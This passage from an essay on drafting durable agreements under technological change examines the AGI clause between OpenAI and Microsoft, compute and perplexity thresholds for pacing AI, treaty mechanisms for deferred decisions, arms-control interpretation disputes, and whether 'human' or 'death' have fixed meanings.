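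In October 2025 the companies agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause is no longer in effect.

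A date and a cap are far easier to apply than any definition of AGI. But by adopting them, the companies gave up the original idea instead of finding a better way to express it. That idea was presumably that no investor should have commercial rights over something so powerful. An enforcer has no authority to drop a promise just because it is hard to apply.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable AI models have often identified them by the amount of computation used to train them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this was a good proxy for several years. Developers made models more capable mainly by training them on a larger scale, and the scale of a training run roughly predicted how capable the model would be. Larger runs also took scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track. California's law on frontier models,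 SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

On December 4th, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes a warning from Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone may miss capable models. Anthropic had been proposing a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

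Lowering the threshold only delays the problem. Suppose better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After ten years, a developer who stayed just under 10²⁶ operations could build what would have taken about 6 × 10³⁰ at the start. The meaning of the threshold would have been clear throughout that decade. A proxy term can stay perfectly determinate while it loses its connection to what the drafters cared about.

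The same problem affects treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that many proposed agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous systems.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the model itself instead of the effort that went into it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes i-th in a text of N tokens, then

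loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss.

Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. They would commit not to cross a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI figures that put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. This means the models' uncertainty fell from roughly that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 2.1.

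One objection is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with Σ ln pᵢ = −120 for both, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160. Their losses are 1.00 and 0.75, so a limit of 0.8 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this objection on behalf of Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word. Defenders of the proposal correctly replied that this is not hard to adjust for, since one can divide by the number of characters instead. Agreeing on a test text is harder. Each company now uses its own private code, and a shared text would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

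The more serious objection is that pretraining is only part of how developers make a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward a model for good results. According to the Rupture Brief, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 has about the same pretraining score as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

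In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the most capable ones (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true at the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into the stages the cap didn't cover. Kaplan expects them to do this, and thinks the result could be more dangerous.

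The proposal has a doubtful concept of its own. The limit is a number, but the condition for lifting it is that people can understand and monitor AI well enough, and companies could argue about that as easily as about AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that when OpenAI's leaders backed perplexity as a shared measure on November 30th, they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

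Drafters who can't find an exact term can still choose which kind of mistake to risk. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses of computing power make AI more capable, so that an agreement could restrict them. They admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and decide that it is better to include a harmless activity than to leave out a harmful one.

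The two powers could have treated "suffering" the same way. A limit on stress hormones would protect most animals but not the strange mind, which has none. A ban on putting any system into a state it makes sacrifices to avoid would protect the strange mind, but arguably also a chess program that sacrifices its queen to escape checkmate. That may be acceptable if the powers can do without chess programs or list them as an exception.

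### Leaving the decision for later

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a trade-off in choosing the condition for relaxing an agreement's limits on AI. The condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has passed, and verifiable, meaning that everyone can tell whether it holds. These aims usually conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but a poor indicator of danger, while progress in safety research is a much better indicator but harder to judge.

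Finke recommends that the parties leave the condition open. The limits would apply for the first five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax them. The parties would then accept the organisation's conditions, extend the arrangement by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985, whose parties committed to research because they didn't yet know which measures to take.

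O'Keefe's report on agreements that should survive advanced AI has a general name for this, "constrained temporal decision transmission". The parties bind themselves now to a decision that someone will make later, when people know more, and they limit that decision by standards they set in advance. O'Keefe finds five tools for it in existing law:

- Under an option, one party makes an offer that it can't withdraw, and the other decides later whether to accept. One power could buy the right to have any new kind of mind protected at a price they fix today.
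- Impossibility doctrines release the parties when circumstances change dramatically. The treaty version, in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.
- Standards are deliberately imprecise terms, such as "reasonable", whose demands depend on the circumstances.
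- A renegotiation clause releases the parties from a duty in certain events and expects them to agree on a new one.
- Third-party resolution gives someone else the authority to make a binding decision.

Standards differ from the other tools because they add doubtful words instead of removing them. The others require parties who still exist, a third party both accept, or, for the impossibility doctrines, a willingness to let the promise lapse. O'Keefe concedes that lawyers did not design these tools for changes as radical as those advanced AI might bring, and that flexibility may not be worth having if a powerful party could exploit it.

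Setting a date for renegotiation has its own drawback. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that great powers might first divide only the resources they could use within about 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one party has become much stronger by the time of the review, it can demand better terms. Both parties may expect this and race for a strong position, which could wreck the deal before it expires.

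### A judge that nobody has built yet

The same paper proposes that a future AI model could settle some deals. In its example, Ava and Ben bet on whether moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, is roughly correct. They agree now on the wording of the question, the date they will ask it, and a developer they both more or less trust. They also agree on tests of fairness, openness and rigour that the developer's model must pass. On that date, the model rules for Ava or Ben, or cancels the bet. The model has no personal ties to either of them, and outsiders may be able to check it for bias more easily than they could check a human.

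This seems workable for a bet, since Ava and Ben both want an answer and neither will be able to rig it. It isn't enough for the two powers. Suppose they agree to ask a future model whether a copied person is "human" within the meaning of their agreement. Unless the question specifies which to follow, the model has to choose between the old usage, the purpose of the clause and what the signatories would have said, as a court would. Ava and Ben also accepted the risk of losing, whereas a wrong answer about the copied woman would harm someone who never agreed to the procedure.

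The paper also suggests clauses that would let an agreed future model void a badly conceived deal. The model would have to find that a party seriously misjudged the terms given what it could have known when it signed, not merely that it regrets losing a fair bet. That standard suits rash deals but not deals whose concepts later fail. Signatories who could not have known about mind copying did not misjudge the terms in this sense, so the clause would not release them. A looser clause might, but voiding the whole agreement would cancel the border along with the right to leave, and the stronger power would have a strong incentive to ask for that. The best safeguard for this problem may be the paper's simplest, a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can commit, say 10 per cent, which would limit the loss from a mistake.

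### Contracts about outcomes

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that it often doesn't matter if the parties to a contract can't describe the future. If the parties can foresee how much each possible outcome will be worth to them and how likely it is, they can write the contract in terms of those values and fill in the descriptions later.

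Suppose the two powers expect that one of them will someday do something the other finds abhorrent, though neither can say what. Ending the practice would be worth 10 units to the objecting power and would cost the owner either 6 or 12. They agree that the owner should stop without payment if its cost is 6 but may carry on if it is 12. When the case comes up, both powers will know the true cost, but the enforcer won't. They therefore sign this procedure:

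1. The objecting power describes the practice, and the owner declares its cost.
2. If the owner declares 6, it must stop. If it declares 12, it may carry on unless the other power challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the owner may accept 9 units from the challenger in return for stopping. If it accepts, it also pays the challenger a fine of 20. If it refuses, each power pays 20 to an outsider.

An owner whose cost really is 12 would refuse, because accepting would leave it with 9 − 12 − 20 = −23, while refusing leaves it with −20. The challenger would also lose 20, so it has no reason to challenge an honest owner. An owner who lied and whose cost is 6 would accept, because 9 − 6 − 20 = −17 is better than −20. The challenger would then gain 10 − 9 + 20 = 21, so it will challenge every lie. Knowing this, the owner tells the truth and loses only 6. The text the powers signed contains nothing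 about minds or suffering, and the enforcer only has to check that the practice has stopped and collect the fines.

Oliver Hart and John Moore objected in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that parties can renegotiate. Suppose the owner, whose cost is 6, lies, is challenged and refuses the 9 units. Each power must now pay an outsider 20 units. They would do better to cancel the contract, end the practice and keep the money, which would give them a joint gain of 10 − 6 = 4 instead of a loss of 40. If they split the 44-unit improvement equally, each ends up 2 units ahead. The owner has therefore gained 2 by lying, when honesty would have cost it 6. Each power would also have gained 2 by bargaining over the ban without a contract, so the contract has achieved nothing. Hart and Moore showed that when the possibilities are complex enough and the parties can't rule out renegotiation,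 a long-term contract may be no better than having none.

The procedure therefore depends largely on whether the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. Ordinary courts are little help, because they will usually enforce any new deal both sides want. Forethought's paper describes hypothetical AI systems that would hold a power to the terms even against the interests of the power that built them. Such an enforcer could make the procedure work, but it would also be dangerous. An enforcer that rejected every joint request to change the terms would have blocked the 1818 repair, in which two governments replaced an impossible boundary with the 49th parallel.

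Maskin and Tirole's condition is also hard to meet in these cases. Powers that can't picture the strange mind may have no idea whether ending the practice will be worth 10 units to them or 10,000. Like the hypothetical bargain, the procedure also leaves out the harm the practice does to the mind.

### Which words would last?

Powers that want to divide the reachable universe might prefer to define their shares by mass or energy. These concepts also depend on physical theories, though they seem more stable than "human". "Mass" turned out to cover two quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass, which differ significantly for a fast enough ship. Physicists have no generally accepted way to calculate the total energy of an expanding universe in general relativity, so "half of all the energy" may not refer to any amount. Even where it does, half the energy need not be half the useful energy,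 since energy spread thinly as low-temperature heat can do very little work.

Some wordings are still safer than others. A share survives better than an absolute amount, because a half is still a half after a correction that changes both sides' holdings by the same factor. A procedure can avoid units altogether. For example, one power could divide the resources into two lots and the other could choose between them. The first can make the lots equal by its own standards and the second can take the one it prefers, even if they value different things. They would still have to agree on which resources to divide and who could choose for each power.

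A right is harder to restate in this way. The powers might have avoided the word "human" by writing that anything may leave if it asks to on three separate days, in a language the border officials understand. A clerk could apply that rule, and the copied woman could leave. But the rule would also allow a loudspeaker playing a recording of the request to leave, and it would not allow a newborn baby to. To exclude the loudspeaker, the drafters would have to write about minds again, because they would need to distinguish asking from making the right sounds.

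## Do strict or loose definitions invite more evasion? The record of arms control

The loudspeaker could leave because a strict rule covers whatever meets its terms. Defenders of purposive interpretation fear a more deliberate version of this, in which a party builds something just outside a ban and defeats the agreement's purpose without breaking it. Defenders of fixed meaning worry more that enforcers could stretch a loose word to impose duties nobody had accepted. Weapons treaties are useful for comparing the two dangers because the parties are rivals and engineers keep building things the negotiators had never seen.

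### A cruiser with a flight deck

On July 18th, 1976, the Soviet warship Kiev sailed from the Black Sea through the Turkish Straits into the Mediterranean. It displaced 40,000 tons and had a 600-foot flight deck, helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft. The Montreux Convention of 1936 limits foreign warships passing through the Straits to a total of 15,000 tons at any one time. Black Sea countries may exceed this limit with "capital ships", which must go through one at a time with no more than two destroyers. A large cruiser counts as a capital ship but an aircraft carrier does not, so no carrier of the Kiev's size could lawfully pass. The Soviet Union had classified the Kiev as an "antisubmarine cruiser", and the port authorities in Istanbul accepted this classification.

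The Soviet navy could change the label because the convention's definition of a carrier isn't very strict. An annex defines a carrier as a warship designed or adapted primarily for carrying and operating aircraft at sea, and adds that a flight deck alone doesn't make a ship a carrier. The Kiev also had heavy anti-ship missiles, so the Soviet navy could argue that aircraft were not its main purpose. A cruder definition, such as any warship with a flight deck longer than 300 feet, would have ruled out that argument.

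Turkey, which controls the straits, was the closest the convention had to an enforcer. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the Turks argued that a ship formally classified as a cruiser could pass freely, and they also wanted to avoid a conflict that might lead the Soviets to demand changes to the convention. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still maintains that aircraft carriers "can in no way pass", whoever owns them. Miller and Hine (1990), in *Soviet Carriers in the Turkish Straits*, expected the next Soviet carrier to revive the dispute.

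### Less than one orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to "place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons", or to station such weapons in space "in any other manner". On November 3rd of that year, a few weeks after the treaty came into force, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a "fractional orbital bombardment system". An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls on its target. The Soviet weapon would enter an orbit about 100 miles up, where some early-warning radars would miss it. A rocket would then slow it so that it fell before it had completed a full orbit.

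In the LBJ Library's transcript, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), a reporter asked whether the Soviets hadn't agreed to keep weapons out of space. McNamara replied that they had agreed "not to place warheads in full orbit", and that this was "a fractional orbit, not a full orbit".

Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the government's space council, pointed out in a memo the next day that the word "full" does not appear in Article IV. He added that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it is high and fast enough to complete a revolution, even if someone brings it down first. In that ordinary sense of "orbit", a nuclear warhead on such a path would break the treaty.

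Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council's staff, called this "an interesting technical point". His main defence of the tests was that nobody had evidence of a warhead on board. But he also argued that the treaty's purpose was to stop countries from keeping nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime as a means of terror or blackmail, whereas the new weapon would stay on the ground until a war, like any other missile. The State Department went further and told American embassies that even a test with a live warhead would not have been a violation.

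The treaty's precise wording would therefore have prohibited this weapon once it carried a warhead, although people often describe the weapon as a way around such wording. American officials relied on the treaty's purpose to allow it. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* concludes that their interpretation owed more to the need for Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than to a close reading of the text. The Soviet Union first deployed the system in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, and gave it up within twenty years without orbiting a warhead. In March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented a new missile that appeared to take the same long route around the Earth. The United States accused Russia of breaking a different treaty, but not this one.

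### A clause for weapons nobody had invented

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against ballistic missiles, so that each would remain exposed to the other's retaliation. Article II of their Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bars both sides from acting to "develop, test, or deploy" sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ABM systems (text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

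The negotiators knew that someone might find another way to shoot down a missile, such as a laser, and they addressed this in Agreed Statement D of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists). If anyone created systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them and agree those limits by amending the treaty. The stated aim was to keep either side from deploying any ABM system beyond the few fixed sites the treaty allowed.

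In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that envisaged defences in space. On October 6th, 1985, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM treaty allowed systems based on new physical concepts to be tested and developed, and banned only their deployment. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended this reading by arguing that the treaty's articles cover only the kinds of system that existed in 1972, so Statement D alone governs later ones (De Tar, 1988, *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*). A paper in the Congressional Record, which the CIA filed as *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), added that Statement D would be superfluous if the articles already covered future systems.

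Supporters of the traditional interpretation could answer that Article V bans lasers in space, while Statement D covers lasers at the permitted sites on land, which a party may create and test but not deploy without a further agreement. On this reading, neither provision is redundant. De Tar, who also reviewed the negotiating record, concluded that the parties meant to restrict future systems as well as existing ones.

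Sofaer's reading, known as the "broad interpretation", allowed more testing because it narrowed the ban, limiting the meaning of "ABM system" to the hardware of 1972. The negotiators had written Statement D to keep new technology under the treaty, but thirteen years later it became the main basis for arguing that the treaty didn't cover such technology.

The day after McFarlane's appearance, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, sent him a memo, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which called the legal question ambiguous and noted that the Soviet negotiators had resisted strict controls on futuristic systems. But the United States was also accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Agreed Statement F exempts radars for tracking objects in space, without qualification, so the American charge depended on reading that exemption in light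 of the whole treaty, while the Soviets read it by itself. If the Americans now read Statement D by itself to allow their lasers, they would weaken their own case against the radar. Nitze added that the traditional interpretation allowed the entire $26 billion programme planned for the next five years.

Some officials wanted to go further. A memo published by the State Department mentions a proposal for an interpretation "broader than the broad interpretation".

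Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's Armed Services Committee, studied the ratification debate, the parties' later practice and the secret negotiating record. In 1987 he declared that the administration had been wrong about all three (Los Angeles Times, *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*). Nunn held that a treaty means what the Senate was told it meant when it consented. The Senate then voted to limit "Star Wars" testing (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of ‘Star Wars’ System*). In July 1993 the Clinton administration confirmed that the ban on space-based and mobile systems applied "without regard to the technology utilized" (Malamud 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*).

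This left open where a missile defence begins. The lawyer John Rhinelander told Nitze that the real issue was what counts as a component, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The United States and Russia later settled part of that question with speed limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that defences against shorter-range missiles would fall outside the treaty's limits if their interceptors flew slower than 3 kilometres a second and nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second. For faster interceptors, each country still had to judge for itself whether the treaty applied. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the treaty, and did so six months later (Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). A party that is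 free to withdraw has less need to argue about words, so an agreement with no exit, like that of the two powers, may lead to more arguments like Sofaer's.

### Purpose inside the definition

Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention instead defines chemical weapons to include any toxic chemical, and any chemical used to make one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Chlorine held to treat drinking water is therefore legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone loads it into an artillery shell. The definition also covers poisons the drafters did not foresee.

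The convention also has three lists of named chemicals, called schedules, that set out what the parties must declare and what inspectors must check. The schedules are for verification and do not limit the definition.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals did not list the poison at the time. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, treats the case as a failure of precise drafting, reasoning that the convention lists every banned substance and that its members therefore could not find Russia in breach.

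That misreads the convention, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. A novichok used this way is a chemical weapon whether or not a schedule names it. Russia denied carrying out the attack and did not argue that the poison was legal.

The gap in the schedules still mattered because routine inspections depend on them. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two new chemical families, which by one estimate covered at least 3 × 10¹¹ possible molecules, many of them not very toxic. Canfil reports that Russia's counterproposal for the same families covered seven molecules. In November 2019 the parties agreed on a compromise that took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that resembled two of the new entries but matched neither. Canfil infers that lists will keep having gaps, which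 seems right. In this treaty, though, a gap in the list weakens inspection but does not weaken the ban.

Even when a party can't deny that the convention covers a chemical, it may argue that it used the chemical for a permitted purpose, such as law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a gas related to the painkiller fentanyl, which killed more than a hundred hostages. It was unclear whether this counted as law enforcement under the convention. The parties didn't decide until 2021, when they voted that spraying such drugs into the air does not.

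The two powers could have copied this structure, with a general ban on causing suffering and a separate list of practices for inspectors to look for. Neither could then have defended a new practice on the grounds that it wasn't on the list. But the chemists' definition depends on death and injury, which doctors can recognise in any person or animal that a gas might reach, whereas nobody can yet recognise suffering in the strange mind.

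### An imaginary satellite and 450 lawyers

Canfil also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than the novichok case. It tests a distinction between two kinds of imprecise word. A general word covers a wide class, as "vehicle" covers carts and cars, while a vague word, like "heap", has no sharp boundary. Canfil expected readers to agree that a ban worded generally covers a new invention, but to disagree about whether a ban worded vaguely does.

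The participants were 450 advanced law students and practising lawyers from 62 countries, recruited through American law schools. They entered a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes, and the typical entrant spent more than two hours on a legal brief. The scenario was set in 2039, when a treaty limits each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. One country has invented a new satellite, and the brief had to argue whether the treaty restricts it. Canfil randomly varied three things:

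- The satellite either differed from earlier ones only in small ways or followed a path that never exactly repeats, around the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
- The treaty's definition was either specific, referring for instance to a "planetary barycenter" (a centre of gravity), or imprecise, with two general provisions ("gravitational centerpoint") and two vague ones.
- The client was either a neutral registration authority or the government that had invented the satellite and badly wanted to launch it.

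Canfil scored the answers on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more confidence that the treaty restricted the satellite. The specific wording had a coefficient of 1.659 for the ordinary satellite and −4.837 for the novel one. Lawyers readily applied the specific text to the ordinary satellite and mostly refused to apply it to the novel one. With the imprecise text, they tended to conclude that the treaty restricted both. The client made little difference to the scores (−0.272, not statistically significant), but it changed the arguments. Lawyers for the neutral authority relied more on the plain meaning of the text, while those who advised the government to hold back warned it about its credibility.

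The result for specific wording is convincing but not very surprising. A limit on satellites that circle a planet's centre of gravity arguably doesn't cover one that circles something else, so these lawyers may just have read the text correctly. The result for general wording is more useful because it suggests that lawyers don't treat every imprecise word as a loophole. But nobody saw a text that was only vague, so the experiment can't show that vagueness causes disagreement.

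The entrants also faced only mild pressure from the client. Judges marked the briefs for clarity, consistency and persuasiveness, so an entrant could win by giving the government advice it didn't want. Sofaer, by contrast, worked for an administration that wanted a particular answer, and he gave that answer. Canfil accepts that agreement among lawyers may not be enough to make a state comply.

Canfil's example of general wording that held is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has fewer than 350 words. It condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". In March 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using "super tear gas", which included an agent that could kill 1 or 2 per cent of those exposed. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it. When President Nixon wanted to join,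 an internal review in August 1969 found that opinion probably favoured reading the protocol to cover tear gas. Among America's allies, only Australia and Portugal would openly support the opposite view. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of such gases in war, except for defensive purposes that save lives, and the United States joined.

General words, and the embarrassment of being almost alone in reading them narrowly, do seem to have led a powerful state to make a concession. But it took ten years, and by then American troops had left Vietnam, so the United States gave up little. The Chemical Weapons Convention also includes a separate sentence against using riot control agents as a method of warfare, which would hardly have been needed if the general words had settled the matter.

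### The disputes that never happened

In the cases of the Kiev, the orbital weapon and the space lasers, someone read a restriction narrowly, and nobody used a loose word to impose a new duty. Only the tear gas dispute comes close to the imposition of new duties that defenders of fixed meaning fear. This seems to favour the defenders of purpose, but arms control has few courts that could broaden a treaty's meaning, and Turkey, which had the power to stop the Kiev, let it pass. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how a strong and independent enforcer would behave.

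These cases also give little reason to trust either method by itself. American officials relied on purpose over text to excuse the orbital weapon, but on a single sentence over purpose when they tried to exempt their lasers. In both the Straits and the orbital case, the government best placed to object had other reasons to avoid a quarrel. Sofaer's reading failed because a senator with access to the records wanted to dispute it.

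Famous disputes are also an unrepresentative sample. *System Shocks*, an earlier thesis by Canfil, found that only some of the inventions that upset a military balance also upset treaties, and that states sometimes conceal a new weapon instead of arguing for it. When a state shelves a design because its lawyers say the treaty covers it, there may be no public dispute to count. No one knows how many clauses of each kind there are, either. Suppose historians could name eight evasions of strict clauses and four of loose ones. If diplomats had written 400 strict clauses and 40 loose ones, the strict clauses would have failed 2 per cent of the time and the loose ones 10 per cent, even though the strict ones were evaded twice as many times.

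To settle the question, researchers would have to choose which clauses to study before looking for disputes about them. People who did not know the outcomes would rate how general and how vague each clause is. Others would list the later inventions relevant to each clause, including those never built, and search government archives for what lawyers advised about each invention. Researchers could test the other fear, that judges will extend a treaty too far, by doing the same study on treaties that have a court and comparing the judges' extensions with what the negotiators had expressly refused to accept.

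## Is there a fact about who is human?

Better drafting might reduce evasion, but it can't show whether the copied woman is human. The answer depends partly on whether there is a fact to discover. If "human" names a kind with real boundaries, as "gold" seems to, the enforcer can investigate the copy and report whether she falls within them. Otherwise, the enforcer could learn everything about her and still have to decide whether to count her as human.

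People use the word "human" in at least four senses. It can mean a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, a living organism of that species, a person (a being that can reason and make plans), or someone to whom the law gives a certain status. On signing day, these senses applied to nearly the same beings. A newborn baby can't reason, yet the law protects it fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* recounts that Thomas Aquinas put humans in a kind of rational beings that also included angels and God. If "human" means a rational being, something without a body could qualify, and some members of our species would not. People have also distinguished these senses for bad reasons, as Aristotle did when he counted slaves as human but held that they could not deliberate.

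### Species as lineages

Every gold atom has 79 protons, and any atom with 79 protons is gold. Biologists have found no comparable trait that all humans have and nothing else has, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains why they are unlikely to find one. Mutation can remove any trait from some future member of a species, and related species inherit many of the same genes.

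The biologist Michael Ghiselin, in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), and the philosopher David Hull, in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), concluded that a species is a single thing spread out over space and time, with organisms as its parts, rather than a kind of thing. Hull argued that natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on, which requires each generation to be causally connected to the next. Whatever evolves by natural selection must therefore be one continuous lineage. On this view, copper can turn up anywhere in the universe, but an animal exactly like a tiger that evolved separately on another planet would not be a tiger, just as a boy who looks exactly like your son is not a member of your family.

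On this account, there is a fact about who is human in the biological sense, and it depends on descent. Descendants with gills or four arms would still be human as long as they belonged to the lineage. A mind that engineers built from scratch would not be, however human it seemed in conversation. Hull allowed an exception for a synthetic being that had children with ordinary humans, because it would have joined the lineage. The copied woman has not joined it. Her lawyer could argue that she inherited her traits from a human more completely than any baby does, but she contributes nothing to the next generation of the species. If copies began to reproduce and evolve among themselves, they would look more like a new branch than part of the human one.

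Descent would be an odd basis for a right, though. Suppose people's descendants live in a row of twenty star systems and can have children only with people up to five systems away. Genes can still travel the whole row in steps, so a biologist who defines species by interbreeding would count one species. Then a war kills everyone in systems 8 to 12. People in system 7 can no longer have children with people in system 13, so the lineage has split, although none of the survivors has changed. *Human Nature* describes a species as a stretch of the evolutionary tree that ends when it splits again or dies out. An enforcer who took this literally would find that neither group was *Homo sapiens* any more and that everyone had therefore lost the right to leave.

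Some philosophers reject the lineage view. Richard Boyd treats a species as a cluster of properties that occur together because something, such as interbreeding, keeps them together. He thinks similarity ultimately matters more than descent, so the tiger's double might be a tiger. Michael Devitt thinks species have inner essences, which explain, for example, why zebras have stripes. Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of "species". All of these accounts would classify almost everyone alive on signing day the same way, and most would probably exclude the copied woman, who has neither a human body nor human descent. So the biological question of whether she is human probably has an answer, which is no. But the enforcer can't learn from biology whether the two powers were using "human" in the biological sense.

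### Moving the line at death

Doctors and lawmakers have moved the boundary between a living human and a dead one within living memory. Before ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working, courts thought the boundary was obvious. In April 1957 Hugh and Lucy Smith were in a car accident in Arkansas. Hugh was dead at the scene, and Lucy died seventeen days later without regaining consciousness. Someone petitioned the courts to find that both had died in the crash, and offered to prove it with modern medical science. In 1958 the state's supreme court refused to consider the evidence because "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

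Ten years later the Harvard Medical School committee discussed this case in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). Besides the demand for organs, the committee cited the burden that comatose patients placed on their families and hospitals that needed the beds. To count as dead under its new criterion, a patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no reflexes, and no attempt to breathe when doctors turned off the respirator for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis, and doctors had to repeat the tests at least a day later.

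The committee also advised doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the respirator. Otherwise, it explained, they would be turning it off on someone who was still alive under existing law. It saw no need for a new statute, because American law treated death as a question of fact for physicians. But the courts had relied on doctors to find out whether heartbeat and breathing had stopped, not to choose a different test.

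Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, traces what happened next. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain haemorrhage, without his family's consent. The family sued and lost in 1972, on the ground that Tucker was already dead when the operation began. Kansas passed the first statute on brain death in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme, and other states followed with different wordings. To replace these differing statutes, a national body that drafts model laws wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which a presidential commission defended in 1981. Thirty-seven states have adopted the act, under which a person is dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

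The commission deliberately avoided the philosophical dispute. Robert Veatch had argued that a human being dies when consciousness is permanently lost, even if the organism lives on. Richard Roelofs replied that nobody doubts a frog survives the loss of its cerebrum, and that it was hard to see why humans should be different. Veatch was talking about the person and Roelofs about the organism. Roelofs also distinguished the question of whether brain death is a kind of death, as a square is a kind of rectangle, from the practical question of whether doctors should treat it as death, which was the only one the drafters needed to answer.

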